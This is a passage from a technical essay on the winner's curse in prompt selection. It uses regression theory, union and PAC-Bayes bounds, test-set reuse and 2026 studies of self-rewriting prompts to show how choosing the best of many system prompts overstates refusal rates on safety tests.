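where θ₀ is the vector of true means, Z is the noise, and Hₛ is the matrix that turns outcomes into model s's fitted values. For a model fixed in advance the term is zero. When the data choose the model, the noise helps to decide which one wins, and the covariances need not cancel. The omission was itself a small case of selection bias, in the same form as the identity for prompts.

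The original upper bound for |S| candidate models was 20 log |S| plus 0.054 times the number of covariates in the largest model. The corrected bound has no explicit constant and, when the best model's risk is large enough, grows like the square root of that risk, measured in units of σ², times log |S|. Cauchois and colleagues conclude that the main results still hold "with a few tweaks", and they extend them to a wider class of estimators. The correction does not affect the definition of excess optimism or the inequality used above, and the corrected results rely on both.

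### Twenty prompts written as a regression

If selection bias and coefficient exaggeration were the same error, the high-dimensional theory of Sur and Candès should predict how far the selected prompt's reported rate is from its true rate. The running example can be written as a logistic regression. Each of the 4,000 responses is an observation, the outcome is whether the model refused, and the covariates are 20 indicators, one per prompt, equal to 1 for responses obtained with that prompt. The dimension ratio is 20/4,000, or 0.005.

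At κ = 0.005, the theory predicts almost no exaggeration. With a log-odds variance of γ² = 5, the exaggeration factor α\* is 1.168 at κ = 0.1. Its excess over 1 grows faster than in proportion to κ, so at κ = 0.005 the factor should be below 1.01. But the winner's average score of 97.6% corresponds to log-odds of 3.72, about 26% above the true value of 2.94. Dividing the winning coefficient by 1.01 would lower the winner's rate by less than a tenth of a percentage point and leave nearly all of the 2.6-point overstatement.

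The prediction fails because α\* describes where the estimates are centred on average, while the developer has searched the noise around that centre for the most favourable value. The theory's conditions also don't hold here, since indicators are not Gaussian and the example has a large common log-odds, but that isn't why the winner is so far off. Ordinary exaggeration is small in this regression. A standard small-sample approximation for this exact design shows that the estimated log-odds of a prompt fixed in advance are too high by about 0.05, or 1.6%.

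Under this coding, κ also does not depend on how many prompts the developer tried. With K prompts and n requests, there are K covariates and K × n responses, so κ is always 1/n.

| Candidate prompts | Responses | κ | Average winning score | Overstatement (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 200 | 0.005 | 95.0% | 0 |
| 20 | 4,000 | 0.005 | 97.6% | 2.6 |
| 200 | 40,000 | 0.005 | 98.6% | 3.6 |
| 2,000 | 400,000 | 0.005 | 99.3% | 4.3 |

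All the candidates in the table have a true refusal rate of 95% and independent errors. A reader who knew only κ could not tell whether a reported failure rate was accurate or was 0.7% when the true rate was 5%.

The opposite case is possible too, with severe overfitting and no bias in the reported rate. Maximum likelihood sets the derivative of the log-likelihood with respect to each parameter to zero. For the intercept this gives

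Σᵢ (yᵢ − p̂ᵢ) = 0,

where p̂ᵢ is the fitted probability of refusal. The average fitted probability therefore equals the observed refusal rate exactly, whenever a finite estimate exists. An analyst could fit hundreds of covariates to a few thousand responses, get coefficients that are half again too large, and still recover an overall rate that is unbiased for a prompt fixed in advance.

Overfitting a regression exaggerates effects in both directions. A feature that raises the refusal rate gets a coefficient that is too positive, and a feature that lowers it gets one that is too negative. The fitted probabilities spread toward 0 and 1, but their average stays the same. Choosing the best prompt biases the reported rate only upward, because the developer keeps the highest score and discards scores lowered by bad luck.

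The two errors also respond differently to more data. With 20 equally good candidate prompts, the overstatement from choosing the best one falls from 2.6 points at 200 requests to about 1.4 at 800 and 0.3 at 20,000. A developer can always reduce it by testing the same prompts on more requests, but more observations don't reduce the regression error if the analyst adds covariates in proportion, because κ stays the same.

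### Predicting failures from features of the prompt

The regression theory does apply when the analyst uses several hundred features of the wording to predict which requests will get a harmful answer. In the earlier example with κ = 0.2 and γ² = 5, maximum likelihood multiplies the log-odds by 1.499, so a true failure probability of 5% is estimated at about 1.2% (log-odds of −4.41).

Selection makes this worse. Suppose the analyst uses the model to find safe kinds of request and picks those with a predicted failure probability of 1.2%. The relevant question is now how often requests *with that prediction* fail. In the theory, the true and fitted log-odds of a new request are jointly normal, and the average true value for a given prediction is the fitted value multiplied by

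α\*γ² / η² = (1.499 × 5) / 15.7 ≈ 0.48,

where η² is the variance of the fitted log-odds. A fitted value of −4.41 then corresponds to an average true value of about −2.1. The true values vary around that average with a standard deviation of about 1.2, and allowing for this, about 16% of such requests fail. Dividing the fitted log-odds by α\* would suggest 5%. That correction is right for a request picked without regard to its prediction, but a very low prediction is partly luck, and the analyst has gone looking for low predictions.

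These figures come from a model without an intercept, in which failures and refusals are equally common overall and 5% is the probability for one particular kind of request. They cannot be used to correct a test in which the model refuses 95% of all requests. When outcomes are that unbalanced, κ = 0.2 is above the limit for a finite estimate, so the analyst would usually have no finite estimate to correct.

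Counting parameters can mislead even at lower ratios of parameters to observations. *Resampling Plans and the Estimation of Prediction Error* (2021) describes a simulation based on 200 transplant patients, 138 of whom developed anemia. The logistic regression had 17 parameters including an intercept, so κ was 0.085. Classical theory puts the covariance measure of degrees of freedom at about 17, but the estimates averaged 23 over 100 simulated data sets. The fit was therefore about a third more optimistic than its number of parameters suggested, which is the direction high-dimensional theory predicts.

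### A parameter for every prompt and every item

Coefficient exaggeration and selection can meet when a developer uses a regression to save on testing. Maia Polo, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient multi-prompt evaluation of LLMs*, developed PromptEval to estimate a model's accuracy under a hundred or more prompt templates without running every template on every item. Its simplest version uses the Rasch model from educational testing. Each template i has a parameter θᵢ for how well it works, each item j has a difficulty βⱼ, and

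log-odds of a correct answer = θᵢ − βⱼ.

This is a logistic regression with one indicator for each template and one for each item. The developer tests a small, balanced sample of template–item pairs and fits the parameters by maximum likelihood. A template's estimated score combines its observed results on the items it was tested on with the model's predictions for the other items.

The method works well for its main purpose, describing how accuracy varies across templates. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects, it accurately estimated the spread across 100 templates using as many evaluations as it takes to run two of them in full. Even the Rasch version generally did much better than averaging each template's observed results.

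Maia Polo and colleagues warn, however, that the Rasch model's many parameters can degrade the estimates when few evaluations are available. On BIG-bench Hard, a set of difficult reasoning tasks, they had 100 items per task and between 136 and 188 templates, so the model had at least 235 free parameters. They fitted it to between 200 and 1,600 evaluations. With 1,600 evaluations, κ is between 0.15 and 0.18, and with 200, there are more parameters than observations.

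Some of these estimates are infinite, because a template that makes no errors on the items it was tried on separates the data. In the running example, suppose the developer tests each of the 20 prompts on only ten requests. About twelve prompts will refuse all ten, and their maximum likelihood estimates will all be infinite. Software that returns finite numbers for them has either added a penalty or stopped early, and the ranking at the top may depend on which it did.

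Maia Polo and colleagues prove that PromptEval's estimates converge to the right distribution, but they assume that the fitted parameters converge to their true values. To justify this, they cite classical results for a fixed number of covariates. Those results don't apply to the Rasch model, where the number of covariates grows with every template and item. Other versions of PromptEval replace the template parameters with a short numerical description of each template's text, in one case 25 numbers. These versions gave the best results overall. Having fewer parameters probably helped, though the descriptions also add information that the Rasch model lacks.

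If a sparse fit exaggerates the template parameters, it overestimates good templates and underestimates bad ones. The experiments are compatible with this, since for the versions with text descriptions, 200 evaluations were often enough to estimate the median template accurately, while the best and worst templates needed more. But ordinary noise would also make the extremes harder to estimate, and the published errors are absolute values, so they don't show whether the estimates for the top templates were too high.

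A developer who picks the template with the highest fitted score adds selection bias to any exaggeration in the fit, and at the top of the ranking both inflate the score. Maia Polo and colleagues also tested PromptEval for choosing templates. They found that it had lower regret, the true score of the best template minus the true score of the chosen one, than an existing method with the same kinds of covariates. Regret is the right measure for deciding which template to deploy, but it doesn't measure how accurate the winner's fitted score is. If 20 templates are equally good, regret is zero whichever one is chosen, but the winner's fitted score can still be far too high.

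A complete table of results would not solve the problem either. PromptEval estimates the score each template would get on all the items in the benchmark, which is different from its rate on fresh data. Fitted to all 4,000 responses in the running example, the Rasch model has 219 free parameters, and κ rises from 0.005 to 0.055. But maximum likelihood makes each prompt's average fitted probability equal its observed refusal rate, so the same prompt still ranks first, with the same average score of 97.6%.

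## How large can the bias from choosing the best of many prompts be?

When all K candidates are equally good, the bias depends on K and on the standard error of a single score. If the errors are independent and normally distributed, the winner's score is too high on average by the standard error multiplied by the expected maximum of K standard normal variables. For 20 candidates, the bias is 1.87 standard errors.

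| Candidates K | Expected maximum, in standard errors | Upper bound √(2 ln K) |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56 | 1.18 |
| 5 | 1.16 | 1.79 |
| 20 | 1.87 | 2.45 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 3.03 |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 3.72 |

Growth is slow: fifty times as many candidates, from 20 to 1,000, add only 1.4 standard errors. The bound in the last column comes from a short argument. Let M be the largest of the K errors and λ any positive number. Then e^(λM) is one of K exponentials, so it is at most their sum, and each of them has expected value e^(λ²/2). Because the exponential function is convex, e^(λE[M]) is at most the expected value of e^(λM). Together these give

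E[M] ≤ (ln K)/λ + λ/2,

and the right side is smallest, at √(2 ln K), when λ = √(2 ln K). The argument never uses independence, so the bound also covers correlated errors.

In the running example, the normal approximation gives a bias of 1.87 standard errors, or 2.9 points, slightly more than the exact figure of 2.6. It overestimates the bias because a refusal rate cannot exceed 100%. For the best of 2,000 prompts, it would give 5.3 points, although the true rate is only 5 points below a perfect score. The approximation can be accurate on real tasks. Hu and Tang found that the winner's curse in their self-rewriting systems was as large as a noise model implies.

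Xu and colleagues use the same reasoning to estimate how many items a test needs. Keeping the expected bias below ε takes about (δ/ε)² items, where δ is the expected maximum for a one-item test. For 20 equal prompts at 95%, δ is 1.87 × 0.218, or 0.41, so the test needs about 6,600 requests to keep the bias below half a percentage point.

### Unequal prompts and shared failures

Two prompts are enough to show what reduces the bias. Let g be the gap between their true rates and θ the standard deviation of the difference between their scores. With normal errors, the winner's score is too high on average by

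θ × φ(g/θ),

where φ is the standard normal density. Noise that raises or lowers both scores together has no effect on which prompt wins, so it drops out.

If the true refusal rate is 95% with both prompts and the errors in the two measured rates are independent, θ is 2.2 points and the bias is 0.87 points. If the true rates differ by twice θ, or about 4.4 points, and the noise stays the same, the bias falls to 0.12 points.

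θ is smaller when prompts fail on the same requests. For two equally good prompts, θ is √(d/n), where d is the share of requests that one prompt refuses and the other answers. If each prompt is right on 95% of requests and their errors are independent, d is 9.5%. If they disagree on only 2% of requests, the bias is 0.4 points, less than half as large as with independent errors.

Correlation also reduces the bias in longer lists of prompts. When every pair of scores has correlation ρ, the bias is √(1 − ρ) times what it would be with independent errors. At a correlation of 0.75, which means that two prompts share about three quarters of their failures, the bias for 20 prompts falls from 2.9 points to 1.4 under the normal approximation. The effective number of candidates, meaning the number of independent prompts that would give the same bias, is then between three and four.

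Xu and colleagues prove a general version for large tests, assuming that the candidates fall into groups that each share one true rate, with fixed gaps between groups. The winner's bias then depends, to first order, only on the candidates tied for best and the correlations among their errors. Clearly worse candidates don't add to it, however many the developer tried. With 200 requests, few candidates are clearly worse, because a two-point gap is little more than one standard error.

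### A bound for any way of choosing

The formulas so far assume that the highest score wins. Russo and Zou (2016), in *How much does your data exploration overfit?*, bound the bias for any selection rule. If each candidate's score is an average over n items, the expected overstatement is at most

σ √(2I/n).

Here σ limits the noise in a single item, whose distribution must have tails no heavier than those of a normal variable with standard deviation σ. For any yes-or-no outcome, σ = 1/2 is large enough. The term I is the mutual information between the choice and the noisy scores, meaning how much learning the scores reduces uncertainty about which candidate the developer chose. It is zero if the developer ignores the scores. Its maximum is ln K, which it reaches when the developer picks the highest-scoring candidate and all candidates are equally likely to have the highest score.

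For the running example, the bound is 0.5 × √(2 × 3.00/200), or 8.7 points. That is more than three times the exact bias, and more than the 5 points by which any score can exceed a true rate of 95%. The bound is loose mostly because it uses σ = 0.5. When the true rate is above 50%, the standard deviation of a single outcome is also a valid σ for upward errors. At 95% it is 0.218, which lowers the bound to 3.8 points, but the developer would need to know the true rate to use it.

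The bound is more useful for comparing ways of choosing a prompt. If a developer picks the cheapest prompt, or the one that did best on a separate set of requests, the choice doesn't depend on the luck in these 200 scores, so I is zero and the score is unbiased. In a subtler case from biology, described by Russo and Zou, an analyst picks the marker with the largest sample variance and reports its mean. The choice depends heavily on the data, but the sample variance and sample mean of normal data are independent, so there is no bias.

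The quantity I also falls when one candidate stands out, because the choice is then easier to predict. Russo and Zou simulated 1,000 estimates, 999 with a true value of zero, and found that the bias shrank as they raised the other true value from one standard error to four. At four, the bias is about 1.1 standard errors by direct calculation, compared with 3.24 when all 1,000 true values are equal.

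The same method covers a developer who publishes several results. Suppose it runs one prompt on 20 test sets of 200 requests each, all with a true refusal rate of 95%, and publishes the five best results. A random pick from the best m₀ of m results still leaves ln m₀ of uncertainty about the choice, so I is ln m − ln m₀. The average of the published results is therefore too high by at most

√(2 ln(m/m₀))

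standard errors. For five out of 20 this is 1.67, or 2.6 points. The exact value for normal errors is 1.21 standard errors, or 1.9 points. Publishing five results looks more thorough than publishing one, but the average keeps about two thirds of the bias of the single best result. If the test sets also differ in difficulty, the published average misleads for a second reason, which this bound does not cover.

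### From average bias to a confidence limit

Correcting for the average bias gives the right rate on average over many tests, but how much luck improves the selected prompt's result varies from test to test. A regulator who needs assurance about one published rate wants an upper limit on the failure rate that is rarely too low.

Suppose the selected prompt has 5 failures in 200 requests. If it had been the only prompt, fixed in advance, the exact one-sided 95% upper limit on its failure rate would be 5.2%, the rate at which 5 or fewer failures have a 5% probability. If it is instead the best of 20 prompts with the same true failure rate, a limit computed this way is below the true rate about four times in ten.

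The simplest correction divides the 5% risk of error equally among the 20 candidates, so the developer computes each prompt's limit at level 0.05/20, or 0.25%. The chance that any of the limits is too low, including the winner's, is then at most 20 × 0.25%, or 5%. This is a union bound, and it holds however the candidates' errors are correlated. With 5 failures, the limit rises to 7.4%. In the running example, the winner's limit is too low only when the winner has 2 failures or fewer, which happens 4.6% of the time.

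Learning theory usually combines the union bound with Hoeffding's inequality, which limits the error of any average of values between 0 and 1. The margin is

√( ln(K/0.05) / (2n) ),

or 12.2 points for 20 prompts and 200 requests, which puts the limit at 14.7% instead of 7.4%. Hoeffding's inequality is simple, but it allows for the noise of a 50% rate even when the observed rate is 97.5%. For safety rates near 100%, developers should use the exact binomial limit.

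### Prompts the developer could have reached

These limits apply only if the developer wrote all the prompts before seeing any scores. In practice, a developer tries a prompt, looks at the score, and revises the wording. The twentieth prompt then depends on chance in the first nineteen scores, and therefore on the same requests that will be used to test it.

A union bound still works if it covers every prompt that the developer could have reached under some pattern of scores. *The Ladder* (Blum and Hardt, 2015) represents these possibilities as a tree, with the first attempt at the root and a branch for each score it might receive. A test on n requests has n + 1 possible scores, so after k − 1 rounds there can be (n + 1)^(k−1) different next attempts, a count given in *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse* (Mania, Miller and colleagues, 2019). For 20 prompts and 200 requests, this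 is 201^19, or roughly 10^44. K must include all of these possible prompts, even though the developer tested only 20.

Coarser feedback keeps the tree smaller. Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015) point out in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* that if b bits can describe everything an analyst has learned, the analyst can reach at most 2^b different next steps. If the developer learns only whether each new prompt beats the best so far, twenty rounds lead to at most 2^19 prompts in all, about half a million. The textbook *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021) uses the term "leaderboard principle" for the assumption that researchers care only about whether they beat the best result so far. A developer who reads which requests failed can gain up to 200 bits per round, which makes the tree far larger than scores alone would.

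The table applies both kinds of limit to a winner with 5 failures in 200.

| Prompts that the limit must cover | ln K | Hoeffding margin (points) | Exact limit on the failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| One, fixed in advance | 0 | 8.7 | 5.2% |
| 20, fixed in advance | 3.0 | 12.2 | 7.4% |
| 2,000, fixed in advance | 7.6 | 16.3 | 10.3% |
| All that 20 rounds of "better or not" could reach | 13.2 | 20 | 13.3% |
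| All that 20 rounds of exact scores could reach | 101 | 51 | 46% |
| Every prompt of 50 tokens | 576 | 120 | 95% |

The last row assumes nothing about the search except the prompt's length. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens (words or parts of words), there are 100,000^50 possible prompts of 50 tokens. The natural logarithm of that number is 576, in units called nats. The resulting margin of 120 points is useless for a rate that runs from 0 to 100, and reducing it to 3 points would take over 320,000 requests.

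A better proof can't fix this without further assumptions about the model or the search. *On the Capability and Limitation of Hard Prompt* (Yu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) proves a bound for all prompts up to a given length, and shows that the number of items it requires must grow in proportion to that length. As a worst case, the paper constructs a transformer, the type of network behind current language models, for which every possible sample has a prompt that works on that sample and almost nowhere else. By the paper's formula, 87 tokens are enough to produce a gap of 95 points on 200 items. But this network was built to memorize, and the proof gives no reason to expect the same of a model trained on ordinary text.

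### Giving likely prompts a larger share

A union bound doesn't have to treat all prompts alike. PAC-Bayes bounds, from a branch of learning theory that combines worst-case guarantees with prior probabilities, give more of the permitted risk to prompts that were likely from the start. Akinwande, Jiang and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding prompt engineering may not require rethinking generalization*, take these probabilities from a language model. If that model assigns the chosen prompt a probability P, then with probability 1 − δ the true error rate exceeds the measured one by at most

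√( (ln(1/P) + ln(n/δ) + 2) / (2n − 1) ).

The penalty for a prompt is ln(1/P), where P is the probability assigned to that prompt. This penalty is much lower for ordinary English than for a random string of the same length. The developer must fix the probabilities before seeing the test items, but can then use any search method, including an adaptive one.

Akinwande and colleagues tested this on CLIP, a model that classifies images by comparing them with written descriptions of each class. The bounds were tight on large data sets. On ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, handwritten prompts had a test error of 25.6% and a PAC-Bayes bound of 31.9%. The bound was 44.8% when all prompts were treated as equally likely.

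With 200 images, 20 for each of ten classes, a greedy search that kept adding the best-scoring token found prompts with an error of 2.0% on those images and 13.8% on test images. The PAC-Bayes bound was 63.4%. Unlike the 167.5% bound from equal weights, this is below 100%, but it is still too high to help anyone decide whether to trust the 2.0%.

Madras, Safyan and Zhang (2025), in *Prompts Generalize with Low Data*, tried to improve the bound for small samples. They had Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash classify online comments as hate speech or not. They also gave a short description of the task to the language model that supplied the prompt probabilities, which made relevant prompts more likely. An automatic search for the lowest bound found "Is this hate speech?", which has a negative log probability of 17.4 nats. Its bound was 46.8%, and its test error was 11.2%. A search for accuracy alone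 produced a long question listing race, religion and other characteristics, with a negative log probability of 83.3 nats. This prompt had the lowest training error, 8.7%, but its test error was 14.1%, and its bound was 95.3% even after an adjustment to the same sample size. The test errors are too close, given their uncertainty, to show that the shorter prompt is better.

Exact binomial limits can use the same weights if each prompt's share of the 5% risk is proportional to its probability. With 5 failures in 200, the upper limit on the failure rate is 15.5% for a prompt with a negative log probability of 17.4 nats, and 41% for one at 83.3 nats. A language-model prior therefore gives much tighter limits than counting every possible prompt, and these limits hold for any search. But if 20 prompts are listed in advance, each is at only 3 nats and the limit is 7.4%. System prompts are usually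 much longer than one question, so any such prior gives them a low probability.

### How reuse wears out a test set

A test set protects less against overfitting each time the developer sees a score and acts on it. According to Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2014) in *Preserving Statistical Validity in Adaptive Data Analysis*, the number of items needed to answer m questions accurately grows like ln m when the questions are fixed in advance. When the questions depend on earlier exact answers, the number can grow in proportion to m, even after a single round of adaptation.

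Blum and Hardt describe an attack on a prediction competition with n hidden yes-or-no labels. A contestant submits k random lists of answers, keeps those that score better than half, and then submits the majority vote of the lists kept. Each of these lists agrees with the hidden labels slightly more often than chance, and the vote combines these small advantages. The final score exceeds 50% by an amount that grows like √(k/n), although the contestant has learned nothing that helps on new items. Picking the best of k fixed lists would produce an excess of only about √(ln k/n).

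The same thing can happen without bad intent. In a 2015 experiment, Dwork and colleagues generated 10,000 training cases and 10,000 held-out cases, each with 10,000 random attributes and a random label. An analyst selected the 500 attributes most correlated with the label in the training data, keeping only those whose correlation the held-out data confirmed, and combined them into a classifier. Its accuracy was over 63% on the held-out cases and 50% on new ones. The held-out result was too high because the analyst had already used those cases to choose the attributes.

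Several methods slow the wear by revealing less:

- Adding random noise to each answer lets a test set of n items support a number of adaptive questions that grows roughly like n² instead of n, according to Dwork and colleagues' 2014 paper.
- Thresholdout, from their 2015 paper, compares the training score with the held-out score and returns the training score if the two roughly agree. It reveals a noisy held-out score only when they don't. In the experiment above, it prevented the false 63%.
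- Blum and Hardt's Ladder publishes a new score only if it beats the previous best by a set margin. Its error grows at most like (ln(kn)/n)^(1/3).
- Blanc (2024), in *Subsampling Suffices for Adaptive Data Analysis*, shows that computing each answer from a small random subset of the items also works, without any specially designed noise. The number of items needed then grows with the square root of the number of questions.

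None of these guarantees is much help in the running example, which has 20 prompts and 200 requests. The Ladder's error bound there is 0.35, or 35 percentage points, before multiplying by its unspecified constant.

Worst-case theory probably overstates the bias for prompts. The attack works because a contestant controls the answer to every item and can combine answers by vote. A developer who merges ten instructions that scored well by chance into one system prompt doesn't get the majority vote of their results. Candidates also tend to fail on the same items. Mania and colleagues examined 66 image classifiers on ImageNet and found that two of them were both right or both wrong on 85% of images on average, compared with 62% if their errors had been independent. With 50,000 images, the standard union bound guarantees that measured accuracy is within one point of true accuracy for about 257,000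 classifiers fixed in advance, and allowing for similarity raises that number fourfold. For a fixed number of classifiers, however, allowing for similarity shrinks the margin by only about 4%, because the margin depends on the logarithm of K.

Actual competitions have also shown less bias than the worst case. Blum and Hardt reanalyzed 1,785 submissions to a photo-quality contest on Kaggle, a competition website, where entrants could see their scores on 3,600 public test items and adjust their submissions. The top 50 submissions did slightly better on 8,400 hidden items than on the public ones, a difference that could have been due to chance.

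## What bias has been measured when language-model prompts are selected?

Developers often choose prompts using far fewer items than the 3,600 in the Kaggle photo contest. Two 2026 studies of selection on such small sets found that the winning prompts' scores were too high by between about one and twenty points. Both studies used tasks with a known right answer, so they measured accuracy, not refusals.

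### Models that rewrite their own instructions

Hu and Tang had Alibaba's Qwen language models improve their own instructions. Each model started with a one-sentence instruction, such as "Classify the question." In each of 20 rounds, it received its current instruction and four of its own mistakes, and wrote up to four new versions. The loop scored these on a small selection set, the same one every round, and kept the best version if it beat the current instruction. Hu and Tang estimated the fresh-data rate on another 600 items that the loop never used.

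The three tasks were classifying questions by the type of answer they need (TREC, 50 types), classifying customers' messages to a bank by purpose (Banking77, 77 purposes), and solving grade-school math problems (GSM8K). Hu and Tang wrote down the design and five hypotheses before the main runs. They also took the examples of mistakes from a separate pool, so a larger selection set improved the measurement without giving the model more information.

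The table gives averages over eight runs, in percentage points. The model names give the number of parameters in billions.

| Model and task | Final score minus held-out accuracy: 16 items | 64 items | 256 items | Held-out gain: 16 items | 256 items |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B, TREC | 17.3 | 8.0 | 1.4 | 13.7 | 24.2 |
| 7B, TREC | 16.6 | 5.4 | 1.3 | 14.0 | 20.4 |
| 1.5B, Banking77 | 13.2 | 5.3 | 2.7 | −0.6 | −0.5 |
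| 1.5B, GSM8K | 19.6 | 12.2 | 4.9 | 1.5 | 3.1 |

On Banking77 with 16 items, the loop's selection score rose by 12.5 points while held-out accuracy fell slightly.

An excess of 17 points on 16 items can't be applied directly to a test with 200 items, so it is more useful to express the excess in standard errors. At the accuracies these models reached, one score on 16 items has a standard error of 11 to 13 points. The excess on TREC and GSM8K is about 1.3 to 1.6 standard errors with 16 items, and between 0.4 and 1.7 with 256 items. If 80 prompts were equally good and had independent errors, the excess would be 2.4 standard errors. The measured bias is smaller, as one would expect when prompts differ in quality and share some of their errors.

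### How much of the winner's lead is real

Hu and Tang treat the measured gain of each rewrite as its true gain plus two errors. All rewrites in a round share one of these, because they face the same items and the same current instruction, and it has no influence on which of them wins. The other error belongs to the single rewrite. If s is the standard deviation of the true gains within a round and e that of the individual errors, the reliability ratio is

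s² / (s² + e²).

It gives the share of the winner's lead over the round's average that remains, on average, on new items. If s and e are both 6 points, the best of four rewrites leads the average by 8.7 points, and half of that lead remains. If e is still 6 points but s is 0.6, about what the 7B model showed on Banking77, the winner leads by 6.2 points, but less than a tenth of a point remains.

To check the formula, Hu and Tang repeatedly split the held-out items into a simulated selection set and a remainder. With 16 items for selection, between 1% and 51% of the winner's lead was real, depending on the model and task. Across nine settings and 8 to 256 selection items, the formula's predicted share was off by 0.064 on average. The error fell to 0.034 when they used the observed distribution of true gains, which included large losses from some rewrites, instead of a normal distribution.

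### Why most later rewrites did harm

On TREC, 75% to 100% of the first-round rewrites beat the one-sentence instruction. In later rounds, across all tasks, only 4% to 39% of rewrites improved on the current instruction, and rewrites lowered the score by an average of 0.2 to 13.5 points. Using a larger model to write the rewrites changed little.

A probable reason is that "Classify the question." leaves a lot of room for improvement, while a rewrite prompted by four mistakes can more easily make a good instruction worse. Hu and Tang didn't test this explanation directly, but one follow-up fits it. When they started a newer model, Qwen3.5-4B, from an instruction that already worked well, only 5% of its TREC rewrites helped, and the average rewrite lowered the score by 14 points.

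Measured gains are also too high when the loop accepts a harmful rewrite by chance. If a rewrite lowers accuracy by one standard error of its measured gain, the loop rejects it 84% of the time. In the other 16% of cases, it appears to raise accuracy by about half a standard error on average, so the measurement overstates its effect by about 1.5 standard errors.

The loops that started from a good instruction most closely resemble a developer improving a prompt that already works. Over eight runs with 16 items, the average reported gains were 14.8 points on TREC and 11.7 on Banking77, while held-out accuracy changed by −1.5 and +0.2 points. With 256 items, the reported gains were 6.0 and 3.6 points, and the held-out gains were 4.6 and 2.0.

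### Where the noise model missed

With 16 items, the main runs accepted 21 rewrites in the first round. Their gains were overstated by 9.1 points on average, and the noise model, using the spread of true gains from earlier pilot runs, predicted 9.0. This near-perfect agreement hides large errors in both directions:

| Model and task | Accepted rewrites | Observed overstatement | Predicted |
|---|---|---|---|
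| 1.5B, TREC | 6 | 1.9 | 5.9 |
| 7B, TREC | 6 | 9.6 | 7.6 |
| 1.5B, Banking77 | 4 | 12.9 | 7.0 |
| 1.5B, GSM8K | 5 | 13.9 | 16.1 |

Each row has four to six rewrites, so chance could explain much of this. Hu and Tang interpret the result as agreement on average, not as a calibrated prediction for any one task.

For rewrites that replaced an already selected instruction, the model predicted a bias of 9.7 points, but the observed bias was 5.2. The model assumes fresh items in every round, but part of the current instruction's score comes from luck on the same 16 items, and a new rewrite has to beat that score. Hu and Tang call this possible mechanism lock-in. Lock-in may slow the growth of the bias, which still rose from 7.6 points in the first three rounds to 13.6 in rounds 11 to 20. Stricter rules for accepting a rewrite did not reliably produce better instructions over whole runs.

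### Two automatic prompt optimizers

The same study examined two widely used tools, GEPA and MIPROv2. GEPA repeatedly analyses a prompt's failures and rewrites it, then returns the version that scores best on a validation set. MIPROv2 proposes a fixed list of instructions and searches among them. For these tools, Hu and Tang report how much the *gain* over the starting prompt was overstated. This differs from the excess in the final score, because the starting prompt can score too low by chance on a small validation set, which makes the later improvement look larger.

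With 16 validation items, GEPA reported a gain of 45.0 points on TREC, overstating the held-out gain of 18.5 by 26.5 points. On Banking77, it reported a gain of 22.5 points, compared with a held-out gain of 3.7. MIPROv2 overstated its gains on the two datasets by 5.5 and 6.6 points. It chose from only 16 proposed instructions, while GEPA accumulated 91 prompt versions in its 16-item runs. With 256 validation items, none of the four overstatements exceeded 4 points.

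The noise model predicted 14.1 points for GEPA, compared with the 26.5 measured. The prediction is probably too low because GEPA also uses the validation scores to decide which versions to develop further, so luck affects selection more than once. This doesn't undermine the results in *GEPA* (2025), which come from separate test sets. That paper also plots the gap between validation and test scores.

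Other measurements vary widely. In *Beyond Aggregate Accuracy* (2026), 17 optimized prompts gained 7.9 points on validation items but 5.2 on test items, about a third less. On MMLU, a test covering 57 subjects, almost none of the gain was lost. *Understanding When Reflective Prompt and Skill Optimization Helps* (2026) describes a run on HotpotQA, a question-answering task, in which scores rose 15.6 points on the selection items but fell 3.2 points on held-out items.

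### A hundred prompts that behave like a few

The running example is simpler than these loops because the developer chooses once from a fixed list. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Pipeline Selection* (2026), a preprint from August, measures the bias in this case. It uses four tables that record which items a model answered correctly with each candidate prompt. The tables cover three text-classification tasks (the sentiment of film reviews, subjective against objective sentences, and news topics) and two small models, Qwen2.5-1.5B and Llama-3.2-3B. With such a table, a researcher can repeat the choice as often as needed without running the model again.

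The preprint varied the number of prompts from 1 to 100 and the number of items from 20 to 200. The bias grew with the number of prompts and shrank roughly in inverse proportion to the square root of the number of items, as theory predicts. It reached 8.8 points for 100 prompts and 100 items on spotting subjective sentences.

The stored tables also predicted the bias in a live search by an evolutionary optimizer, which generates new prompts from earlier ones. On all three tasks, the observed bias fell within the 90% range obtained by drawing the same numbers of prompts and items from the tables. Adaptive search therefore added no detectable bias in those runs, though a single run can't rule out a modest effect.

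A pool of 105 to 111 prompts behaves like only 1.5 to 3.5 independent ones, according to two estimates in the preprint. One estimate, the participation ratio, measures how much the prompts vary together. The other is the number of independent prompts that would produce the observed selection gap.

Overlap between prompts reduces the bias, although the abstract says that real pools of prompts inflate it beyond the textbook case of independent candidates. Given the abstract's own numbers, the winner's score would be too high by 2.5 standard errors with about 108 independent and equally good prompts, but by less than one standard error with 3.5 such prompts. A reduction in bias also fits the preprint's finding that a correction based on the full number of prompts badly overshoots.

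However, the effective numbers of prompts may be too low. A score on 100 independently drawn items has a standard error of at most 5 points, so a bias of 8.8 points is at least 1.76 standard errors. Selecting the best of about 16 independent prompts would produce a bias of 1.76 standard errors.

Part of the discrepancy may arise because an effective number can understate selection bias. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) found that a panel of nine language models is worth about 2.2 independent votes, because their errors have an average correlation of 0.39. That figure applies to combining votes, not to selecting the best prompt. If nine prompts had equally correlated errors, the best of them would have the selection bias of about five independent prompts, since correlation only multiplies the bias by √(1 − 0.39), or about 0.78. The participation ratio has a similar weakness. For 108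 prompts with a correlation of 0.6 it is 2.7, but the selection bias is that of about 11 independent prompts. The preprint's second estimate should avoid this problem, so the 8.8 points remain partly unexplained. The overlap between prompts is certainly large, but a developer shouldn't assume that selecting from a hundred prompts creates no more selection bias than selecting from two or three.

Each prompt written by a language model counted as 0.017 to 0.041 independent candidates, compared with 0.14 to 0.24 for each handwritten prompt or paraphrase. This is the opposite of the preprint's hypothesis. Some of this difference could be an artifact of pool size, because the effective number of independent candidates per prompt falls as a pool of correlated prompts grows.

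### What carries over to refusal rates

No study appears to have measured this bias for system prompts chosen by their refusal rate, although comparing system prompts by that rate is fairly common. For example, *Can We Prompt Our Way to Safety*, a post on the forum LessWrong, compares system prompts on 200 requests that a model should refuse, the same number as in the running example.

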